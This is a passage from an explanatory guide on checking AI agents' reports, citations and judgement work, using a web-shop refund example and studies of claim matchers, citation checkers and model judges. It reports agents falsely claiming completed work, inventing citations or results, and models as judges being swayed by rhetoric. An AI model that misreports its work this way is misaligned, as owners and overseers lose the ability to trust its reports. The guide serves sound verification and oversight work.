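The substitutions simulate tampering with records after a run. If the agent itself cites the wrong passage during the run, the receipt is still valid because it accurately records that choice. The agent described earlier that reported a service "deployed and healthy" could have attached a valid receipt for the health check, even though the check was of the older version. The number also holds only if the recorder is honest, and it doesn't measure how often agents choose the wrong evidence.

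To measure support, two people independently labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared several automatic tests with these labels:

| Test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt is valid | 99.0% | 93.8% | 1.1 |
| At least half of the claim's words appear in the passage | 88.5% | 32.3% | 2.7 |
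| A language model judges the pair | 88.5% | 12.0% | 7.4 |
| Word overlap, plus fixed rules for numbers, names, dates and opposites | 85.4% | 7.3% | 11.7 |

A valid receipt provided almost no evidence that the cited passage supported the claim. The fixed rules did best, partly because they require every number in the claim to appear in the passage. They would catch a claim of 40 refunds that cites a line showing 37. They would also reject a true claim of 40 refunds that cites a list of 40 rows if the number 40 doesn't appear in it, so the owner would need a program to count the rows. The rules' ratio fell to 8.9 on kinds of wording that the researchers had held out when developing them, compared with 6.9 for the language model.

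### Checking claims of change before the user sees them

Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes a program that compares an agent's reply with its receipts before the user sees the reply. A separate process passes each tool call to the tool and signs a receipt for the result. The program then checks the reply in two stages:

1. A small language model looks for statements that the agent has completed a change outside the conversation, such as "I've sent the refund". The program ignores negated and conditional statements. If it finds no claim of a change, the reply passes.
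2. For each claim it finds, the program looks for a receipt of a successful call. The receipt must match the type of action and any named target, such as a file or an email address, and there must be enough receipts for the number of actions claimed. If nothing matches, the program marks the sentence and produces a prompt asking the agent to correct it.

In the web shop, this could catch a false claim that 40 refunds went out. It would not test the agent's claim to have read every complaint, because reading a complaint changes nothing in the shop.

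On 250 stored cases, the program was right 93.2% of the time. This probably overstates how well it matches claims to receipts, because 100 of the cases were conversations in which the agent had no tools, so there were no receipts to compare. The program scored 91% on those cases with or without its second stage.

A set of 60 newer cases is a better test. These agents used live tools, and Maxwell made some of the calls fail, crash or act on the wrong target. The program caught 25 of the 26 false replies but also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Its accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 58.3% without the receipts. Sound replies were about 16 times as likely as false ones to pass, though this figure depends on the single false reply that the program missed. False replies were only about 2.5 times as likely as sound ones to be flagged.

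Six of the 13 false alarms involved tools whose names the program didn't recognise, such as `git_commit`. The owner could fix this by registering the shop's own tools, but version 0.5.2 doesn't yet allow it. The other seven involved honest sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". These are more worrying, because asking the agent to correct such a sentence might lead it to remove an honest admission. Maxwell accepts more false alarms because each leads to only one retry, while a missed falsehood can corrupt later work.

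A general-purpose language model given the same list of calls was right on 80% of the live cases. The difference between its accuracy and Epistemic Guard's could be due to chance, but Epistemic Guard was nearly eight times faster and needed no graphics processor. Maxwell founded the company that publishes the program and wrote the rules behind many of the labels, so these results need independent confirmation.

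### Checking every claim in a report

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, checks a wider range of claims. It receives the complete report and the transcript up to that point, but nothing later, such as a complaint from the user. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the transcript, and returns a judgement with the relevant excerpt and a reason. It looks for the four categories of false claim from the SWE-chat study.

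As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports that people had labelled:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Faithful claims left alone | 97.76% | 95.83% |
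| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Likelihood ratio when a claim gets no alarm | 7.5 | 2.4 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful claims, which gives a macro-F1 (the average of the two) of 93.06%. The improvement over the plain request was 12.64 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

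In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The saved code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected the difference, but the plain request turned up nothing clearly wrong.

FaithDetector missed 13% of the unfaithful claims and flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. Some of these false alarms come from requiring too much proof. In one case, an agent reported that installing some packages had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

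All these figures depend on the researchers' labels, which they warn may share errors with the detector. The comparison excluded claims they couldn't settle, which were probably among the hardest. It also covered only claims on their list, so a false statement that nobody had extracted couldn't count as a miss.

### Why a narrower question helps

Both methods in that comparison used the same model and read the same transcripts, so the difference came from how the researchers set the task. The four categories may explain only part of the difference, because FaithDetector also had to identify the checkable claims and give evidence for each judgement, which the plain request did not require.

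In *OpenComputer*, a language-model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of the individual items in the tasks' checklists, but on only 79% of whole tasks. Much of this gap could arise because a verdict on a whole task combines verdicts on several items. If a task has three items and the judge is right about each 92.2% of the time, independently, it is right about all three only 78% of the time. A reader who sees only the overall verdict also can't tell which items the judge got wrong.

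Specifying the evidence also helps. Advani's judges had to infer the outcome, while a matcher only has to find a tool result and compare it with a sentence, and it can answer that the record is inconclusive. But FaithDetector uses a much newer model than Advani's judges did, so we can't attribute its better results to the narrower question alone.

### What the agent left out

A report can pass this kind of check even when the task failed. In *AgentSWE*, agents admitted partial completion or failure in 21 reports, and the records contradicted none of them. An agent can also avoid false claims by saying less. The owner of the web shop had asked for a note on the cause of the bug, but the report never mentions it. If the agent forgot to write the note, matching the report's seven claims to the record would not reveal the omission.

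Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured this weakness. Language models compared answers with a complete reference, and 200 of the answers contained only half of the required content. When GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims and checked them, it recognised 16% of these answers as incomplete. When it split the reference into parts and looked for each one in the answer, it recognised 87%. The first method's prompt didn't mention completeness, which may have widened the gap, but a list of the agent's claims still doesn't include what the agent left out.

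The owner therefore needs a second list, made from the original request: a fixed bug, 40 refunds and a note. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reviewing an agent's work on coding tasks. A second model reviewed the work, ran its own checks and returned its findings for the agent to act on. Some reviewers worked only from the task's requirements, while others also tested the agent's claims.

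Both kinds of review raised the share of tasks solved, by an average of 3.9 to 9.5 percentage points. Reviewers that worked from the task alone did 1.0 to 1.5 points better in three of four comparisons and 2.2 points worse in the fourth. These differences are too small and inconsistent to justify using only one of the lists.

### When the matcher is itself a model

FaithDetector is a language model that judges another model's report, so the owner might seem to be trusting one model instead of another. It can misread a log, and if it is similar to the agent, it may make the same mistakes.

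However, its output points to specific passages that a person can check, unlike a general verdict that the job "probably succeeded". If it labels the refund claim "contradicted" and cites the provider's three rejections, the owner can read them in a minute.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that separates the record from the model's interpretation. An ordinary program extracts the agent's messages, tool calls and results from the transcript. A model then groups these records and adds links, for example to show that a test result supports a claim. A reviewer can follow the links from the claim back to the original records. If the model has linked the wrong test, the reviewer will find a real test result and can see that it doesn't support the claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing links that the agent declared separately from those that someone inferred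 later, so readers can tell whose judgement each link represents.

A program can check part of the matcher's work too. In *VERDI* (2026), a model judges each claim and quotes the source in its reasoning, and a program then measures how much of the reasoning is based on real quotations. Invented quotations are a sign that the verdict is unreliable. The web-shop owner could discard any label whose quotation doesn't appear in the harness's transcript.

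With seven claims, the owner can open every link. For longer reports, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record, so that a reviewer can list only the unsupported and contradicted ones. This saves time, but the reviewer would miss the unfaithful claims that the matcher passed, about one in eight in FaithDetector's case. Yang and colleagues advise concentrating on the claims that decide what gets accepted or deployed. For the web shop, the owner should open the evidence for the 40 refunds even if the matcher labelled that claim "supported".

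## Checking the citations in a researched answer

The web-shop agent cited a card-network rule to show that the refunds weren't too late. The harness's transcript shows that the agent opened a page on the network's site, but the owner still doesn't know whether the rule allows the refunds. The agent can't change the network's rulebook, but it chose which page to cite and wrote the sentence that describes it.

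### Six checks, cheapest first

| Check | Who can do it | A citation that passes and still misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program | The link works, but the agent guessed it and never opened the page |
| Did the agent open it? | A program, using the harness's transcript | The agent opened the page, then invented a quotation |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | A program | The quotation is exact, but the next line excludes refunds this late |
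| Does it support the statement? | A reader, perhaps after a model has sorted the citations | A blog post supports the statement but describes last year's rules |
| Is it reliable and current? | A reader, though a program can compare dates | The current rulebook supports the statement, but another chapter sets a deadline |
| Did the agent leave out contrary evidence? | A reader who searches beyond the cited pages | The reader's own search also missed an exception |

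The first three checks take very little computation, so a program can run them on every citation, but they still need some care. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten commercial models and research agents. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, had no copy of the page. By this rule, 3% to 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. Some of these links may have been real, because the archive is incomplete.

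Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker to test and correct their own citations. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. But the checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because of paywalls or sites that block bots. Most of the unclassified links in a sample were live, so a program should report such links as unresolved and leave them for a person to check.

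The program should check every part of a reference to a paper or court decision against a catalogue. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), plain text matching settled 94.1% of the bibliographic fields without a model's judgement. Checking only the title isn't enough. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a reference in which the title was real and the conference was right, but every author was wrong. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns of a similar problem in law, where a quick search may confirm a case's name but not its volume and page.

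An agent may cite a page after seeing only an excerpt in its search results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that showing a small research agent more of each source increased the supported share of its cited claims from 45% to 58%.

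### Invented references in papers and court filings

People who use language models in their own work often don't even check that the cited sources exist. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, the court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

Reviewers miss invented references too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, found the references by scanning 4,841 papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent conference.

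Fabricated references are still rare but becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026.

Invented references can also make the existence check less reliable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of them get past the moderators of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. After publication, they spread into the databases that people use to look up references. A database entry is therefore weaker evidence that a work exists than the text of the work itself.

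### Precision and recall in a short note

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define two measures for the fourth check, whether sources support the statements that cite them:

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with full support from their citations / all statements that need support

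Suppose the agent's note on the card-network rule makes five statements and cites four pages, A to D (the rules are invented):

| Statement | Citations | What a reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| The network allows refunds after the shop's return period has ended | A | A contains this rule |
| The money must go to the card that paid, and can't exceed the price | A, B | A covers the card and B covers the price |
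| The shop has 180 days from the purchase to send a refund | C | The 180 days in C apply to customers' disputes, not to refunds |
| The provider charges no extra fee | None | There is nothing to check |
| The customer's bank doesn't have to approve the refund | A, D | A contains this rule, and D is about something else |

Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. The statement about the card and the price has two citations, and both count because each supports part of the statement and together they support all of it. Three of the five statements are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60%.

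Both measures are needed because an agent can raise either one without doing better research. It could cite every page it found after every sentence, which might raise recall but would lower precision. Or it could delete the statement about the fee, which would raise recall to 75%. The measures also give every statement the same weight, even though one of the two unsupported statements in this note, the 180-day deadline, decides whether the refunds were allowed.

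A statement can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore instructs checkers to judge separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. A page that fails to load doesn't count as contradicting the claim. If the owner finds the 180-day limit elsewhere in the rulebook, the agent was right about the deadline but cited the wrong place.

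### How accurate research agents' citations are

Liu and colleagues had people check the citations from four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision), and 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall). Most later studies use a language model to check the citations.

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave research agents 100 tasks written by experts in 22 fields. A model extracted each cited statement, a program fetched the cited page, and the model decided whether the page supported the statement. The resulting "citation accuracy" resembles precision. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out statements without a citation.

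*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) evaluated answers to 303 questions, more than half of them on debated issues. A model compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, including sources cited for other statements or not cited at all, so this method can also find statements that no listed source supports. These made up 12.5% of the relevant statements from GPT-5's research mode and 53.6% of those from Gemini's.

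The two studies disagree about which company's agent cites most accurately:

| Research agent | Citation accuracy in *DeepResearch Bench* | Citation accuracy in *DeepTRACE* |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% |

The studies used different questions, judges and versions of the products, so we can't attribute the gaps to the agents alone. *DeepTRACE* also gives 40.3% for Gemini in its text, ten points below the figure in its table. A product's published accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its next report will be.

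A working link is very weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. Only 1 of the 2,159 links checked for GPT-5.4 failed, but the cited pages supported just 47.7% of its factual claims. As evidence of support, a working link from that model therefore had a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. Across the 14 models, the share of claims supported ranged from 24.4% to 76.8%.

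Support also fell as the agents searched more, from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150. They suspect that models confuse facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. Their method is strict, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts uncertain cases as failures. But it was equally strict at every limit, so this probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

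*DealsFlow* (2026) found better results for an agent that wrote reports on companies seeking investment. Two reviewers read 240 cited claims in 20 reports and judged 84.2% of them fully supported. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. With about 12 cited claims per report, even a fairly low error rate leaves few reports without a mistake.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

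Checking one citation at a time can miss an overstated conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues studied this problem in seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits and contrary results. A judge then compared the conclusion with everything both models found and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

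In one report, an agent concluded that one design for image-generating models looked more promising than its rival. It cited a paper in which human raters preferred images from that design. But the design scored lower than the rival on another test, shown in a table in the same paper, and the agent ignored this in its conclusion.

The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini's research agent. Luna's rate was only 29%, although it opened few of the pages it cited, so checking which pages an agent opened is a poor substitute for reading its conclusions. The method searches only the documents that the report cites, so it can't find evidence that the agent never cited.

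The web-shop owner can use the same idea by giving the whole rulebook to a model in a new session and asking only for exceptions and deadlines that might apply to late refunds.

### When automatic checkers and readers disagree

Most of these figures come from models, so it matters how often people would agree with them. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a test of 624 pairs of statements and sources, many with planted errors. One statement described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite.

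Six models judged each pair, and a person reviewed all their verdicts. In the 115 cases where the models disagreed about support, individual models matched the person's decision only 43% to 67% of the time. These were the hardest cases in a test designed to be hard, so agreement on ordinary citations should be higher. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small model classified citation failures much as people did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

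*GANDR* (2026) compared a checker for legal answers with two law-trained readers. The checker flagged 87.5% of the statements that the readers questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were right. A checker this accurate can help a reader decide what to read first, but it would miss one problem in eight.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) recommends testing checkers on examples with known answers rather than relying on a majority vote among several models. The models may be strict or lenient in different ways, and a vote can't show which of them is right.

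Models also judge better when they have the results of simpler checks. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), the judging models at first scored the references in medical answers by how well referenced the text looked. When the researchers gave them a list of which references existed, they gave two of the three systems under test an average score of only about 1.4, and the third an average of 4.65.

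An agent can catch many of its own errors when asked to check. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined whether AI systems correctly describe how close earlier papers come to a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked these claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Right claims were therefore about 3.9 times as likely as wrong ones to pass the self-check, a likelihood ratio of (9/12) / (5/26), though the sample is small.

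### Quotations, archived copies and links to the passage

An agent can make its citations easier to check by quoting the exact words it relied on and saying where they appear. A program can then confirm that the words appear in the source, and the reader can read one paragraph instead of the whole source.

Exact quotations may also make the agent's report more accurate. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia in which one agent writes notes on web pages and another turns the notes into a report. They found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from the notes, but in only 3.8% of the excerpts copied directly from a page.

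The researchers then gave the report writer these excerpts instead of the notes. Over 50 tasks, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall could be due to chance, since the standard errors were about four points. A one-sentence instruction telling the writer not to use information without a citation helped about as much.

A quotation can still mislead if the agent cuts it off before an exception, so the reader should see the sentences around it. If the quotation is from a rule, the reader should also see the section heading and the definitions the rule depends on.

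An archived copy lets the reader check a citation even if the page later changes or disappears. The harness should save the copy when the agent opens the page and store it where the agent can't edit it. The copy shows which version the claim was based on, but the owner also needs the live page to see whether a cited rule still applies.

A link can take the reader straight to the passage. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns the position of each cited passage in the source document, and many browsers can open a web page at a phrase included in the link. For the card-network rule, the owner could ask for the quoted sentence, its section number, the rulebook's date and a link to that section.

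### More citations, more work

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but they didn't trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. They trusted answers less when the citations were random, which suggests that they paid some attention to what the answers cited.

Readers can still misjudge which answers to rely on. In the 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, the answers people found most useful tended to have the least precise citations. The researchers suggest that some search engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

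Every citation takes time to check. The Gemini research agent tested by Rao and colleagues produced an average of 113 links per question. If each link took two minutes to check, a reader would need almost four hours. The agent also had the highest rate of invented links in their comparison. Some answers list sources that no statement cites. In *DeepTRACE*, You.com's research agent listed an average of 57 sources and left about two-thirds of them uncited.

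The owner can avoid most of this work by asking the agent for the one or two passages that settle each important point. For the refunds, the passage that sets the deadline matters most, and the owner should look it up on the network's own site even if every automatic check has passed.

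## Judging work that no program can check

Suppose the owner has confirmed every fact and citation in the agent's note on refunds. The owner still doesn't know whether to follow its advice and change the refund policy. Other work has the same problem: a new design for the refunds page, a judgement on what a body of research shows, or a claim to have looked everywhere and found nothing. In each case the owner has to establish that the agent did the work, that the work covers the request, and that it's good. The environment can often provide evidence for the first two:

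| Work | Did the agent do it? | Does it cover the request? | Is it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | The transcript shows which records the agent opened | The note answers each of the owner's questions | Would the new policy help the shop? |
| A page design | The files exist and open | The design includes every screen requested | Would customers find it easier to use? |
| A judgement on research | The tool results contain the papers | The papers match an agreed list | Did the agent weigh them sensibly? |
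| "I looked everywhere and found nothing" | The transcript shows the searches | The files read match the full list | Would the agent have recognised the thing? |

### Finished research that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between finishing work and doing it well. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data differs from the data a model was built for. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, with $3,000 of model use, rented graphics processors and web access.

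The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and delivered complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The researchers found no significant attempt to misrepresent an experiment. A program could have caught some problems, such as text over the nine-page limit, but not the main ones.

Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the two agents' papers from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"). One got a 2 and the other a 1. The researchers objected to poorly chosen data, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests.

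The graders may have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they had spent months on these questions, which few conference reviewers have. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at research, though a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults.

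### Taking out the checkable parts

Most advice contains facts that the owner can check separately. Suppose the agent recommends a longer refund period because 52 of the 130 complaints are about missed deadlines and the change would cost 400 euros a month. The owner can recount the complaints and recalculate the cost from past orders. If only 12 complaints are about missed deadlines, the main reason for the advice is gone. If both figures are right, the owner still has to decide whether the change is worth 400 euros a month.

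A wrong fact in an agent's advice is stronger evidence against the advice than a correct one is for it, because agents can be good at the checkable parts of a task and much weaker at the rest. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compared financial models built by 24 agents with those of students and professional analysts, and found that every agent was better at construction than at judgement. The best agent scored 53.4, while the students averaged 43.2 and each of the 12 senior analysts scored at least 83.8. That agent still did better than the senior analysts on checks of the required file format.

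### Planting items to estimate what a search missed

The transcript shows that all 130 complaints reached the model, but it doesn't show whether the agent noticed what was in them. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed about one in six planted defects even when they had read all the relevant lines.

The owner can use planted items to estimate how much the web-shop agent overlooks:

1. Before the job, write ten invented complaints about refunds that went to the wrong card, and mix them into the agent's copy of the complaints.
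2. Keep a list of the invented complaints where the agent can't read it. Allow refunds only to customers on the saved list, so that nobody pays an invented one.
3. Ask the agent to list every complaint about a wrong card.
4. Count the planted and genuine complaints in its list.

Suppose the agent finds 8 of the 10 planted complaints and 24 genuine ones. If it finds both kinds equally often, then:

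share found = 8 / 10 = 80%

estimated genuine complaints = 24 / 0.80 = 30

So the agent probably missed about six, but this estimate is rough because ten planted items are a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share found is 49% to 94%, so the agent could have missed from 1 to 25.

The share of planted items an agent finds also shows how much to trust a search that found nothing. An agent that finds 80% of planted items would miss a single real one 20% of the time, so "I found nothing" has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.20, or 5. If we assume that agents never report a defect that isn't there, the figures from Smyth and colleagues imply a ratio of about 6 for a defect whose evidence the agent had read in full, and about 1.02 otherwise. When an agent reports no defects in files it hasn't read, that is almost no evidence that the files have none.

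Planted items are useful only if they resemble the real ones. A complaint that says "you refunded the wrong card" is easier to find than a rambling message about money that never arrived, so planting only complaints of the first kind would make the agent seem more thorough than it is. An agent that recognises the planted complaints as a test may also search more carefully than usual.

Smyth and colleagues tested their planted defects before they ran any agents. They checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, that it no longer reported the defect after they removed it, and that every listed file was needed to find it. These checks rule out defects that nobody could find, but they can't show that the planted defects are as hard to find as real ones.

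### Repeating part of the work independently

The owner could also pick 20 complaints at random and sort them by cause before looking at the agent's labels. Disagreements would show which kinds of complaint the agent misunderstands. Even another agent can do useful checks. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been instructed to double-check such work, and it caught all five.

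A second complete search gives another estimate of what is missing, this time without planted items. Suppose the agent finds 24 complaints about wrong cards, an employee finds 20, and 16 appear on both lists:

estimated total = 24 × 20 / 16 = 30

Together they found 28 different complaints, so about two are probably still missing. This method comes from wildlife surveys, where biologists mark some animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

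The calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both searchers notice the obvious complaints and overlook the vague ones, their lists will overlap more. With 19 complaints in common, for example, the estimated total falls to about 25. The two lists already contain 25 different complaints, so the search would look complete when it isn't. Two sessions of the same model are especially likely to have this problem. A different model may help, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence.

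### Grading against an expert's rubric

A rubric is a list of requirements for good work, often with a weight for each. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to grade agents that tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in all, and the agents couldn't see them.

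The items form a tree. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the top of the tree gives the score for the whole attempt. For the advice on the refund policy, the owner might give the facts a weight of 1 and the reasoning a weight of 3. If the note meets both requirements for facts but only one of three for reasoning, it scores:

(1 × 100% + 3 × 33%) / 4 = 50%

The note meets three of the five requirements, or 60%, but scores lower because reasoning has more weight.

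An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model to grade them, at about $66 per attempt. The model's decisions had an F1 of 0.83 against experts' decisions. They also tried a cheaper version in which the model read the agent's code but nobody ran it. For the one agent they compared, these scores correlated with the full scores at only 0.48. The owner should therefore run whatever part of a deliverable can run, even when most of it needs judgement.

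Models have since graded other professional work with similar success. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of rubric items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that a rubric's content affects how strict the grading is more than the choice of model does. When a model revised a rubric, the rubric drifted towards that model's own standard. The owner can ask a model for suggestions but should decide which requirements stay. The agent that did the work shouldn't be allowed to revise them.

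A model may also apply a rubric inconsistently. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that correctly flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as the rubric required. In 17 of the 23 research packages it reviewed, it rounded the average up just enough to recommend acceptance. The paper suggests that models should list their findings and a fixed rule should then compute the verdict.

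### Comparing the work blind with a person's

In a blind comparison, an expert sees two pieces of work without knowing who made them and picks the better one. This works even if the expert can't write down in advance what makes the work good.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a professional's. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

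Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. We can turn this into a rough likelihood ratio if we ignore ties and assume that one version really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with the same probability p:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, so p = 0.82

If an expert is right 82% of the time, their preference has a likelihood ratio of about 0.82 / 0.18, or 4.6. The majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time if their errors were independent. Experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, so the benefit of adding more is probably smaller.

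A newer study, *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), suggests that experts also disagree about strategy. In it, 47 experts wrote 413 questions for European executives and graded six models' answers blind. Two experts' rankings of the same answers had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.34, which means that they put about 67% of pairs in the same order, close to the rate of agreement in GDPval.

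The best model, Fable 5, gave a satisfactory answer to 56.9% of the questions. Experts also wrote answers to 33 of the questions, and 92.4% of these answers were satisfactory. That comparison favors the experts, because they had also written the questions and the grading checklists. They also had to rewrite each question until a weaker model's answers met at most 60% of its checklist. In the direct rankings, which depend less on the checklists, the human answer came first 74% of the time.

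Winning a comparison also doesn't mean that the work is good enough to use. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports a GDPval win rate of 78.8% for its developer's own system, so the 2025 figures are out of date. But in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests whether professional workbooks pass a set standard, the best of 20 model configurations passed only 38.3% of its attempts. The tasks differ, and a win rate measures how often the work beat another version rather than how often it met a standard.

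Blinding can also fail. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok occasionally included its own name in its work. The web-shop owner could have an employee write a second policy note, put both notes in the same format and ask someone who runs another shop to choose the better one. That person may still guess which one the agent wrote.

### What sways a model that judges

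A language model is cheaper than an expert and can apply the same rubric to hundreds of reports. On some professional work, it agrees with experts about as often as they agree with one another. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 rubric items. On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of the items, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%.

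However, wording can change a model's verdict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 conference papers. Each rewrite changed one feature of the style, such as how boldly the paper described its novelty, and the instructions were to preserve the scientific content. Five models then reviewed the results. The average change in the overall score was:

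| Feature | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Boldness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Sophistication of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Modest claims lowered the scores, but plain vocabulary didn't. An agent that states the limits of its work in its report may therefore get a lower score than one that doesn't. Effects varied widely between reviewers, and the largest increase was 0.93 points. Stricter instructions lowered all the scores by an average of 1.36 points but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to style. Some rewrites may also have changed the content slightly, since the models could edit tables and captions.

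Agents' confident closing messages swayed the judges Advani tested, but they don't always have this effect. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had judges assess changes to code and decided at random whether a judge saw the agent's closing message. Seeing it didn't make judges accept more failed changes. One likely reason is that these judges could read the code, while Advani's had to infer the state of a database. A judge of policy advice should therefore get the complaints and sales figures along with the note.

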